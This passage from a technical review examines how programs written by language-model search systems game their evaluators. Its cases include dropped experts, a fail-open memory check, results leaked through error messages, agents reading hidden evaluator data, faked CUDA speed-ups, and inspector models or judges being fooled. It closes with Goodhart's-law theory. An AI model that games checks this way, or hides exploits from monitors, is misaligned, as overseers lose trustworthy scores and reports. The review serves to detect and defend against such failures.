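A program can benefit from this without any special code. An algorithm that finds excellent placements for small cases but is too slow for large ones would time out on the cases that might have lowered its average, so it could outscore a faster algorithm that handled every case.

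Qu and colleagues corrected the fault by recording a load imbalance of 1,000,000 for every failed case. Lower imbalance is better, so this is a severe penalty. If four cases have an imbalance of 2 and the fifth fails, the average is 200,001.6 instead of 2.

They do not report a program that took advantage of the skipped failures, and the best published scores probably did not depend on them. Cheng and colleagues' highest average for PRISM was 26.26. After the correction, all four search systems that Qu and colleagues tested reached the same 26.26, which should be impossible for a program that fails even one case.

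Oved and colleagues' audit provides evidence that incomplete programs can win on PRISM. In 22 of 120 runs, the program with the highest score failed a check on how many requests it served, and the evaluator accepted one that served only 2 per cent of its requests. It is unclear whether these programs crashed on the remaining requests or never attempted them. PRISM's logs recorded the success rate, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the programs without rerunning them. Without that filter, the best program from all three search systems would have been an incomplete one.

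Cheng and colleagues reasonably recommend giving failed programs a reduced score instead of the worst possible one, since a failed program may contain a useful idea. In one of their experiments, a program for reordering database tables ran past its 600-second limit. After an automatic repair, it took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. An evaluator could give incomplete schedules partial credit by ranking them by the number of transactions they place, but put all of them below the worst complete schedule. This would still guide the search without rewarding programs for leaving out transactions.

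### Dropped experts and an undefined memory limit

Some large language models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Heavily used experts need copies on several GPUs. In the load-balancing task EPLB, a program decides how many copies each expert gets and where to put them. The evaluator combines the program's speed with a balance score, which is the average GPU load divided by the highest and equals 1 when the load is even.

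Qu and colleagues found that the original evaluator ignored any expert that had no copies. For example, suppose four GPUs have room for one expert each, and four experts receive 70, 10, 10 and 10 tokens. Giving each expert a GPU produces an average load of 25 and a maximum of 70, for a balance of 0.36. If a program instead puts a copy of the busiest expert on every GPU and drops the other three, each GPU handles 17.5 tokens and the balance is a perfect 1, although no GPU can process the remaining 30 tokens.

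Cheng and colleagues saw an extreme version of this, in which a program balanced the load well by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts. They then required at least one copy of every expert. Qu and colleagues instead added the load of any dropped expert to a single slot. In the small example, that slot would carry 47.5 tokens and the balance would be 25 divided by 47.5, or 0.53, which is much lower than 1 but still better than the 0.36 for serving every expert. The penalty should work well when a program drops experts with a large share of the load, but requiring a copy of each expert is safer.

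PRISM had a separate weakness when the language model could rewrite the whole program file. The file included a variable that set the GPU memory limit, and one rewritten program deleted it. The missing variable caused an error, which the program caught before continuing as if the models fitted. Cheng and colleagues describe the behaviour without printing the code, but a few lines of Python are enough to produce it:

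```
def fits(models):
    try:
        return total_size(models) <= GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT   # no longer defined
    except NameError:
        return True                                     # always fits
```

This check fails open, but here the faulty rule was in the candidate's own code. The candidate could access the limit, just as candidates in GenProg could access the answer files. A search that allows edits only to a marked block of code can keep the limit outside it.

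Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites produced more exploits, and subtler ones, than limited edits. On Cloudcast, the language model was supposed to change only the function that chooses routes. When it could edit the whole file, it wrote a program that left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90 per cent. Limited edits are a sensible precaution, but they protect only the code outside the editable block. A scheduling function inside the block can still return a list of three transactions.

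### Results returned in error messages

Evaluators often send a program's error messages back to the language model so that it can correct the program. But the program controls the text of those messages and can put other information in them.

This affected an experiment in *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) designed to measure how much a language-model agent gains from running its own tests before it submits a program. One group of agents could run tests, and an otherwise identical group could only submit programs for scoring. In one task, bin packing, items arrive one at a time and the program has to fit them into as few bins as possible. The item sequences used for scoring were hidden.

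In two runs without testing tools, agents used failed submissions to get computed results. One agent first submitted a program to find out whether the evaluator would return an error message. It then submitted a program that tried about 150 packing rules on sequences it had generated and raised an error containing the rules' ranking. In the other run, a program raised an error containing its internal counters.

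Neither program revealed the hidden sequences, and a failed submission could not win the search, but it did provide information for writing the next program. The group that was supposed to have no tests had regained a limited way to run them, though each test used up one submission. If this affected the comparison, it probably made the testing tools look slightly less useful than they were. Agents with the tools still produced better packing programs on average for all three language models in the study.

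A more serious leak occurred in an earlier run of another task, which asked for the equation behind a set of population data. The equation included a periodic term, and the evaluator's fitting routine could not find the term's frequency from the default starting point. One program caused an error whose message revealed where the evaluator was stored. Later programs used that location to find and load the training data, ran calculations on it and returned the results in error messages. The correct frequency then spread to the other two islands.

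Peng and colleagues discarded the equation-discovery runs from the group without testing tools and repeated them with stricter rules. The evaluator now returned only the type and line of an error, plus its own message when it rejected a program, and it blocked programs that tried to open files. Fourteen submissions in the new runs tried to extract or load data, but none succeeded. The search still found the frequency by submitting different guesses and comparing their scores. One island came close enough to the true value of about 0.776 on its 107th submission.

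The equation in the discarded run described the data correctly, so it was not an exploit in the sense used here. The experiment was flawed because an agent that was supposed to work without the data had read it. Its success therefore could not show how well the search performs without that help.

### GPU code that skipped the calculation

Programs that run on GPUs are called kernels, and programmers often write them in Nvidia's CUDA language. The usual score for a faster kernel is its speed-up over a reference program:

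$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{reference time}}{\text{candidate time}}$$

If the reference takes 10 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 5 has a speed-up of 2. A kernel that skips the calculation and returns after 0.1 milliseconds has a speed-up of 100, and one that returns after 0.01 has a speed-up of 1,000. The fixed time to start a kernel keeps the ratio from becoming infinite. The speed-up is therefore a meaningful score only if the test catches kernels whose output is wrong.

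In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. It translated programs written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels and then tried to make the kernels faster. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. Lange's *The AI CUDA Engineer* called the accompanying archive "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

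Outside programmers tried to confirm the speed-ups and could not, and by 24 February Sakana AI had issued a correction. In *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the technology site Hackster quotes the company as saying that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this exploit let the system avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) attributes the same words to a Twitter user who had examined the kernels. Hackster's attribution is more likely to be right, since it quotes the company's statement directly.

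A memory exploit can defeat a correctness check in several ways. For example, an evaluator might run the reference program first and then release the memory that held its answer. If the candidate asks for a block of memory of the same size, it may receive that block with the old contents still in it. A kernel that does nothing can then return the correct answer. Clearing the memory between the two runs would prevent this. (This is an illustration, and Sakana AI's fault may have worked differently.)

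Sakana AI researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the problem more systematically in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They tested a new version of their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of tests for GPU code written by language models. The average speed-up was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x after they removed the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50x and 120x.

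A few such results can distort a mean but would barely change a median. If the 3.13 is an ordinary mean over the 200 tasks and genuine kernels average 1.49, three or four false 100-fold speed-ups would account for the whole difference.

These figures come from a different version of the system, so they do not show how much of the original claim of 10 to 100 was false. They also compare different sets of tasks. Removing a task with a loophole also removes any genuine improvement on it, so 1.49 may not be the true average for all 200 tasks.

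The loopholes were mostly in the tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had identified problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. Some of these tasks produced very small numbers. If every correct output is below 0.001 and the test allows an error of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Others gave nearly the same output for different random inputs, so a kernel could pass by returning a stored answer. KernelBench also tested each task with only one input size, so a kernel could pass without working for any other size.

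Some tasks included operations that had no effect on the result. Lange and colleagues count skipping these operations as cheating. That is debatable, because removing unnecessary work is a legitimate way to speed up a program, and the output is still correct. But the speedup shows only that the reference program was wasteful, so it is little evidence that the system can write faster code for useful calculations.

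Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting values and measures time in several ways. On its tasks, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The system also used language models to check kernels for mistakes before running them. After tuning, the models were right about compilation errors 82 per cent of the time, memory errors 80 per cent and numerical errors 73 per cent. At that accuracy, they can save time by filtering out bad kernels, but they cannot replace a test on the hardware.

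A very large speed-up can be real. In a kernel-writing task published by Anthropic, the starting program takes 147,734 processor cycles. Qu and colleagues' agents reduced this to 1,103, 134 times as fast as the starting program. The previous best was 108 times as fast. The starting program was very slow, the evaluator counted cycles in a simulated processor, and a kernel had to give correct results to score. A 100-fold speed-up over PyTorch is harder to believe, because experts have already optimized many of its operations.

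Hardware limits can help distinguish the two cases. An Nvidia H100, the GPU in Lange and colleagues' experiments, can read roughly 3 terabytes a second from its main memory, so a kernel that has to read 3 gigabytes from that memory needs about a millisecond, however well it is written. If the reference takes 5 milliseconds, a reported speed-up of 100 would mean the kernel ran in 0.05 milliseconds, which is impossible if it reads all its data.

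Later researchers have still used Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison, but without trusting its highest scores. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If they found that it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch's own functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, until they accepted one or none were left. They did not run the kernels and used Sakana AI's reported speed-ups for those they accepted, so the comparison could still include exploits that were not apparent from the code.

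## How one false score spreads through a population and how it is stopped

In the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues audited, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Selection had spread it through the top of the archive. How fast an exploit spreads depends on the selection rule.

### How quickly the top scorer takes over

Rudolph, a computer scientist at the University of Dortmund, defines takeover time as the expected number of rounds of selection before a population that began with one copy of its best member consists entirely of copies. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, estimate it for tournament selection. Let $Q$ be the fraction of the population that scores below the best candidate, and $s$ the number of candidates in each tournament. A lower-scoring candidate can win only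 if all $s$ candidates in the draw are lower-scoring ones, so the fraction falls to $Q^s$ after one generation. For a population of $N$, the takeover time is then approximately

$$t^* = \frac{\ln N + \ln(\ln N)}{\ln s}$$

With 1,000 candidates and tournaments of five, this is (6.91 + 1.93) / 1.61, or about 5.5 generations.

| Generation | Expected copies of the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
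| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 118 |
| 4 | 465 |
| 5 | 956 |
| 6 | 1,000 |

The formula does not contain the fitness, so a candidate that scores 1 per cent above the rest takes over as fast as one with an infinite score. Boldi and colleagues give this independence from the scale of the scores as one reason why tournament selection, the standard choice, is more stable than proportional selection.

Fitness-proportional selection gives some protection against a slightly inflated score but none against a huge one, because it copies candidates in proportion to their scores. A candidate that scores 1 per cent higher than the others needs nearly 1,400 generations to fill a population of 1,000, whereas one that scores a million times as high takes about 999 of the 1,000 places in a single generation.

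These estimates leave out mutation and crossover, which can break an exploit as selection copies it. Goldberg and Deb account for this by multiplying the growth from selection by the chance that a feature survives both. In tournaments of five, selection initially multiplies the copies of an exploit by five each generation, so the exploit keeps spreading if more than a fifth of the offspring inherit it intact.

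Language-model searches often choose parents differently, but they can favour one program just as strongly. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that keeps its programs on five islands, with at most five programs on each. Vesper takes the parent from the top fifth of the scores 70 per cent of the time. On a full island, the top fifth is one program, so a program with a false score can supply 70 per cent of that island's parents. After every 50 candidates, Vesper copies the best programs to neighbouring islands. The islands form a ring, so two rounds of copying can carry an exploit to all five.

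### Infinite scores and NaN

According to the GNU C Library manual, as quoted on the website Lightrun, positive infinity is greater than every value except itself and NaN. If a search records its best score so far and that score reaches infinity, no later candidate can replace it, because not even another infinity is greater.

Proportional selection fails differently, because one infinite score makes that candidate's share NaN and every other share zero. A typical selection routine draws a random number and moves down the list of candidates, adding up their shares until the total exceeds that number. A NaN total never exceeds it, so the routine reaches the end of the list and returns the programmer's chosen default, perhaps the last candidate, whose fitness may be poor.

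NaN can also make the result of a comparison depend on the order of the list. Python's ordinary functions behave like this:

```
sorted([3.0, nan, 1.0])    # [3.0, nan, 1.0], unchanged
max([nan, 1.0, 2.0])       # nan
max([1.0, nan, 2.0])       # 2.0
```

The sorting function checks whether each number is smaller than the one before it. It leaves the list 3, NaN, 1 as it is, because NaN is not smaller than 3 and 1 is not smaller than NaN. If these numbers are errors and the search takes the first as the best, it picks the candidate with an error of 3 over the one with an error of 1. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, avoids this by moving every NaN to the end of a sorted array. That works well when low scores are better, but when high scores are better, a search that takes the last ten entries as its top ten will pick the NaNs first.

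If a program replaces its "best so far" record only when a new score is greater, a record that starts as NaN never changes, for the same reason that a NaN drawn first wins a tournament. If the program instead replaces the record whenever the new score is *not less than or equal to* the old one, a NaN can replace a good record, and the next candidate then replaces the NaN, however bad that candidate is. The search loses its best result without any error message.

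Infinite and NaN values turn up in ordinary use of genetic programming. Users of gplearn, a Python library that evolves formulas to fit data, discuss them in the GitHub thread *Improve closure by returning more reasonable values*. One user shows that infinite and NaN predictions pass through the subtraction that calculates the error, and suggests converting each NaN to an infinite error, which ranks last when lower errors are better. Another user gives a short fitness function that does this. But a single infinite error also makes the population's average error infinite, so the average no longer shows whether the search is improving.

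### Guards on the arithmetic and the score

The same discussion covers protected division, which prevents some of these values. In gplearn, division returns 1 whenever the divisor lies between −0.001 and 0.001. Dividing 5 by 0.0011 gives about 4,545, but dividing it by 0.0009 gives 1. The programmer who chose the threshold took it from a genetic-programming textbook and admitted some uncertainty about it. A formula that relies on this sudden drop may fit the data well in gplearn but give a different answer in software with ordinary division.

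Protected division guards only one operation. Formulas can still produce NaN through overflow, and the evaluator's own divisions remain unprotected. A check on the final score catches NaN whatever operation produced it.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) penalized failed runs in a search for better ways to train neural networks. Each candidate was a rule for adjusting a network's weights. A run scored −1 if the training error became infinite or NaN, exceeded 50, or caused a numerical exception. Otherwise its score was its test accuracy, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.05 for low training error. Each candidate was run twice on each of three tasks, and its fitness was the average of the six scores. A rule that scored 0.9 five times and failed once would therefore get 0.58, instead of the 0.9 it would get if failed runs were ignored.

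The check was important because selection was strong. With 50 candidates and tournaments of four, the takeover time is under four generations, and Marfinetz ran 50 generations. But the check can't detect a false score that looks normal. If a fault caused a candidate's accuracy to be recorded as perfect, the candidate would score up to 1.05 and pass. The limit on the bonus also depends on the training error, as Marfinetz defined it, never being negative. If a fault made it −1,000, the bonus would be about 50.

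*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that lost a sound program to a false but finite score. The search evolved rules for shrinking a language model's cache, the stored information about earlier text that the model uses as it writes. In one run, a rule had to discard 83 per cent of the cache while keeping the model as accurate as possible. At iteration 1,073, the search had a genuine rule that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program scored 95.6 by discarding nothing, and the model scores about the same with its full cache.

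The selection function was supposed to move the most useful cache positions to the end and return only those. An edit removed the instruction that cut off the rest, so the function returned every position. It scored only 5 per cent higher than the genuine rule, but the search did not keep the genuine rule. Two earlier runs had produced the same fault. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing instruction in the programs from those runs, their scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0 in a test that discarded 88 per cent of the cache.

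The evaluator now checks what a program returns before measuring quality, and it classes a rule that keeps too much as invalid output. This kind of check catches exploits that produce finite scores, but only if it tests the right property. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the validity check in the transaction-scheduling benchmark confirmed that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction appeared. The program that placed only 3 of 300 transactions, one from each workload, therefore passed as fully valid.

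### Ceilings on the score

An evaluator can also reject implausibly high scores. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a search on Cloudcast, the data-copying task, in which genuine programs reached about 0.01 and exploits typically exceeded 0.015. The researchers found the exploits by reading programs, then discarded everything that scored above 0.015. An exploit that scored 0.012 would still pass, and the limit could also reject a real breakthrough.

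A limit derived from the task itself is safer. Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a standard problem, fitting 26 circles without overlap into a square with sides of 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square. For a fixed total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so it can be no more than

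$$26 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{26\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

Any higher score is impossible. The best known packings score about 2.636, so a false record between that and the limit would look plausible.

### Exact and interval arithmetic

Small numerical errors matter most in mathematical searches, because a new record may beat the old one by very little. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator allows overlaps of up to one millionth so that it doesn't reject valid packings for rounding errors. A search can then enlarge every radius by half a millionth and raise its total score by 0.000013. The best scores from two of Vesper's settings, 2.63599 and 2.63598, differed by less than that.

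Exact arithmetic removes the need for an allowance for rounding error. If a program stores coordinates and radii as fractions of whole numbers of any length, it can test without rounding whether the squared distance between two centres is at least the square of the summed radii. The calculations are slower, and some quantities, such as most square roots, cannot be stored exactly as fractions.

Rounding is only part of the problem when a condition has to hold at infinitely many points. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" checks that tested a property such as positivity only at separate points. For example, the function

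$$f(x) = (x - 0.55)^2 - 0.001$$

is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and every further tenth up to 1, but it is −0.001 at 0.55. A checker that tests only the tenths will accept it, and exact arithmetic at those points would not help.

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For every $x$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the difference $x - 0.55$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, its square between 0 and 0.0025, and $f(x)$ between −0.001 and 0.0015. The range includes negative numbers, so the checker can't certify the function as positive. This method can also reject valid functions. If the program calculates the square as a product of two separate ranges, it gets a range of −0.0025 to 0.0025, and even $(x - 0.55)^2 + 0.001$, which is positive everywhere, fails. Splitting the range into smaller pieces gives tighter results but takes longer.

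Neither method corrects a wrong score definition. The transaction-scheduling simulator had no rounding errors and still rewarded incomplete schedules. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics. In one example, the evaluator rejects malformed output and may subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. Such a penalty helps only if it is larger than the score gained from the error.

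### Keeping candidates away from the evaluator

Isolation prevents a candidate program from changing its own test, as the GenProg program did by deleting the answer files. Cheng and colleagues limit edits to a marked block, which protects the rest of the code only if the search system enforces the limit. In Poudel and colleagues' search, the function that failed at iteration 1,264 was outside the block. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the system applied the edit even though it fell outside them. A reliable system has to reject any edit outside the block or store the protected code separately.

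Even a candidate that cannot change the evaluator may be able to run it. In the Cloudcast search, one program searched the list of currently running functions for the evaluator's simulator and tried to use it to score several plans and return the best. A planner in a real cloud would not have that simulator. Running the candidate as a separate process that receives only the input data would remove its access.

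The candidate's answer can also contain code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, in which candidates cannot modify the evaluation function. One participant found that a candidate had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. In Python, getting an object's length runs one of that object's own methods, so an evaluator that counts items this way runs the candidate's code, which could return 300 for a list of three items. The evaluator can prevent this by accepting only plain numbers and text and building its own list from them.

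Isolation would not have stopped the Cloudcast plans that supplied their own false prices, because those plans were plain data.

### Inspecting programs and experiments

Vesper adds a second agent, which reads each program after it has been scored and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The search excludes flagged programs from becoming parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each setting twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. In some settings, the agents writing the programs could also consult a database of past attempts. The results for the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, were:

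| Inspector | Database | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest raw score | Best score after removing those above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| No | Yes | 742 | – | over 10^10 | 2.63599 |
| No | No | 452 | – | over 10^10 | 2.63599 |

The inspector kept the absurd scores out. But a cutoff at 3, applied after the search, did equally well in runs without the database and better in runs with it. Inspection also used tokens, so the inspected runs produced about a quarter fewer programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection improved the search with this model, but the results in the table do not support that conclusion.

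They had warned that one inflated score could make the rest of a search meaningless. The runs without an inspector still found excellent packings, perhaps before the exploits appeared or from the 30 per cent of parents that came from lower-scoring programs. The published scores do not show which. The false scores were also easy to recognize on this task, so the experiment did not test an inspector where it would be most useful, when a false score is close to a genuine one.

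The inspector flagged nothing in the runs with the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. That model was also the inspector in every setting, so it could have missed exploits in programs it had written itself. But its runs without inspection produced no score above 3 either, which suggests that there were no gross exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues do not compare the flags with human judgements, so the number of legitimate programs that the inspector rejected is unknown.

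An inspector whose verdict affects selection becomes part of the evaluator, and search can find its weaknesses too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Samvelyan and colleagues used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found and favoured prompts that led this second model to classify safe answers as unsafe. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring them was more resistant. In Vesper, a program whose false score gets past the inspector likewise stays in the pool of parents, while programs with more obvious false scores are removed.

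Users can also review an experiment before the search begins. The interface in Bäuerle and colleagues' study let them test an experiment on a small scale, and a critique agent looked for known loopholes in the setup. Eleven mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments over three months, but loopholes were still common. When the researchers interviewed the mathematicians after three or four weeks of use, one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

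The study does not give the number of experiments with loopholes or a comparison without the critique agent, so it can't show how many loopholes the agent prevented. The agent worked from a list of patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen, and a search can find others. To deal with this, participants ran a short experiment, checked the results, corrected the score and started again. They mainly examined pictures and the mathematical objects themselves, because the programs could be more than a thousand lines long.

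### Whether failed programs should get partial scores

Strictly rejecting programs with false scores can also discard useful code. In the gplearn discussion, one user argued that giving unstable formulas the worst fitness amounts to deleting them, while a milder penalty leaves them a small chance to reproduce. Another replied that removing them keeps the remaining population stable.

Under tournament selection, the size of the penalty makes no difference as long as every failure ranks below every success. If 40 per cent of candidates fail, a failed candidate wins a tournament of five only when all five have failed, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. In tournaments of two, it happens 16 per cent of the time. Partial scores still determine which candidate wins these all-failure tournaments, but they do little to preserve useful code when selection is strong.

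Cheng and colleagues' evidence for partial scores comes from repairing programs. Besides the table-reordering program, they repaired a syntax error in a transaction-scheduling program, and the repair raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. This supports keeping the code of failed programs, but that can be done without giving them a competitive score. Their comparison of whole systems also doesn't settle whether failed programs should get partial scores. ShinkaEvolve, which builds only on correct programs, had the best result in 8 of 20 cases, and OpenEvolve, which has no such rule, had the best result in 9. The two systems also differ in many other ways.

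*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model for machine-learning engineering. Its search improves and combines only programs with positive scores and sends the others to a debugging step, so a broken program can contribute its ideas after repair without competing against working ones. During the model's training, a second model read each program before it ran. Programs it judged to be exploits received a score of −0.5 and never ran, which would have protected GenProg's answer files as well as its scores.

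Partial credit is harder to avoid when complete solutions are rare. One mathematician used AlphaEvolve to look for a way to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. The search made little progress because the score changed only when a solution used at least one fewer hyperplane. The mathematician proposed giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but pointed out that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for every missed edge. The penalty for one missed edge must exceed the reward for saving any number of hyperplanes, or an incomplete solution can get the best score.

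## Whether these cases show that stronger search widens the gap between score and goal

A search becomes stronger when it tries more candidates or selects more strictly among them. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), a shared finding of research on proxies is that the gap between score and goal "widens with pressure". The gap can widen because the score rises faster than the true value, or because the true value falls while the score rises. Further search is harmful only in the second case. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an exploit can also be present from the start, or raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

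### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which a score and its goal diverge. The regressional variant needs only random noise in the score, because selecting high scores also selects noise that raised them. In the extremal variant, selection moves candidates into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. The causal variant occurs when someone changes the score without changing what it measures, as a teacher does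 by altering grades. The adversarial variant requires another party with different aims.

Regressional error widens the gap without making search harmful. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A candidate that scores $m$ then has an expected true value of

$$\frac{m}{1+\sigma^2}$$

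If $\sigma$ is 1, a score of 2 corresponds to an expected true value of 1, and a score of 6 corresponds to an expected true value of 3. The gap between score and expected true value grows from 1 to 3, but the higher scorer is still the better choice.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two forms. In one, the designer uses a simplified relation that is accurate only for ordinary cases, like the energy formula that fails when atoms come too close together. In the other, which they call a change in regime, the relation itself changes at some threshold $a$:

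$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the score, $G$ is the true value, and $x$ and $y$ are different corrections. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The transaction-scheduling benchmark fits this equation well. The best complete schedules in Oved and colleagues' runs scored about 4,400, and the program that scored 21,277 left out nearly all the work. An integer overflow fits less well because the threshold is in the force rather than the score.

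The deleted answer files look more like the teacher's altered grades. But Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for changes made by the person who uses the measure, and the adversarial variant for an agent with its own goals. A randomly mutated repair program is neither that person nor such an agent, so not every exploit fits cleanly into their four categories of ways a measure can fail.

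### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. With other distributions, a very high score may be only weak evidence of a candidate's true value. Suppose two candidates have true values of 1 and 0, and their errors are independent of those values. The better candidate needs a slightly smaller error to reach any given score. The table shows how many times as likely it is to reach that score as the other candidate.

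| Score to reach | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | over 10^43 | 2.7 | 1.03 |

(The normal error has standard deviation 1, the exponential error has mean 1, and the power-law error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1.)

A higher score is stronger evidence of a good candidate when errors are normally distributed, but when errors follow a power law, that evidence eventually disappears as scores rise. Almost any candidate that scores 100 does so because of a huge error, and a difference of 1 in true value hardly affects its chance of reaching that score.

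El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when a score equals the true value plus an independent error, the effect of harder selection depends on how both are distributed. Normally distributed errors do almost no harm. If the true value has an upper limit and the error is exponential, harder selection raises the expected true value to a plateau. With a power-law error, it rises at first, then falls back to the average of unselected candidates. If the true value has a heavier tail than the error, harder selection instead raises the expected true value, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extremely good candidate.

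Strong selection on a score can be counterproductive even when the score is highly correlated with the goal. For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal among ordinary candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, that limit is 14 per cent. Selecting the best one in a million would stay within the limit only if the correlation were no lower than about 0.9999999999995.

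El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose measure underestimated how strongly past content shapes a user's preferences. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539 on it. They call the example suggestive, which is fair because the model has only one invented user.

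*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches similar conclusions under more general conditions. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t$ above zero. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. The proof also needs a technical condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness. As the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it approaches the average for unselected candidates. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

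Their main subject is training language models to maximize a learned score. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original model's. The penalty does not rule out rare outputs with enormous scores. With the power-law error in the table, one output in 10^18 has an error above a million. If training raises that chance to one in 100,000, the average score rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003.

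The assumption of independence matters because most exploits affect some candidates and not others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal and the evaluator scores most candidates exactly, but adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 to those whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every true value, yet a score above 6 comes from one of these mediocre candidates more than a million times as often as from a candidate whose true value is above 6. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value tends to 0 as the required score rises. It should tend to 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest errors to reach that score. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops helping.

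*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two other cases in which the error depends on the true value. When the two are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, harder selection keeps raising the true value. In the other case, worse candidates tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors, and the expected true value falls towards its minimum in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $m$ is the required score and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter when $b$ is 3 and to a sixteenth when $b$ is 5. The expected true value therefore falls faster here when the tail is lighter, so heavier tails are not always worse.

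These results describe what happens as the required score grows without limit, but most of the documented exploits don't fit that description. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome in their setting. Feldt's fitness score was bounded, since no program could have fewer than zero penalties, but the bound didn't help because only programs using the exploit reached it. With a crash exploit, there is a small chance of a false score higher than any legitimate one, so a theory in which larger errors become gradually rarer does little to explain it.

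### Gradual decline and its newer measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a gradual decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using language models much weaker than today's. One large scoring model stood in for the true goal, and smaller models trained to imitate it supplied the proxy scores. When the researchers generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the gain in true score followed the curve

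$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

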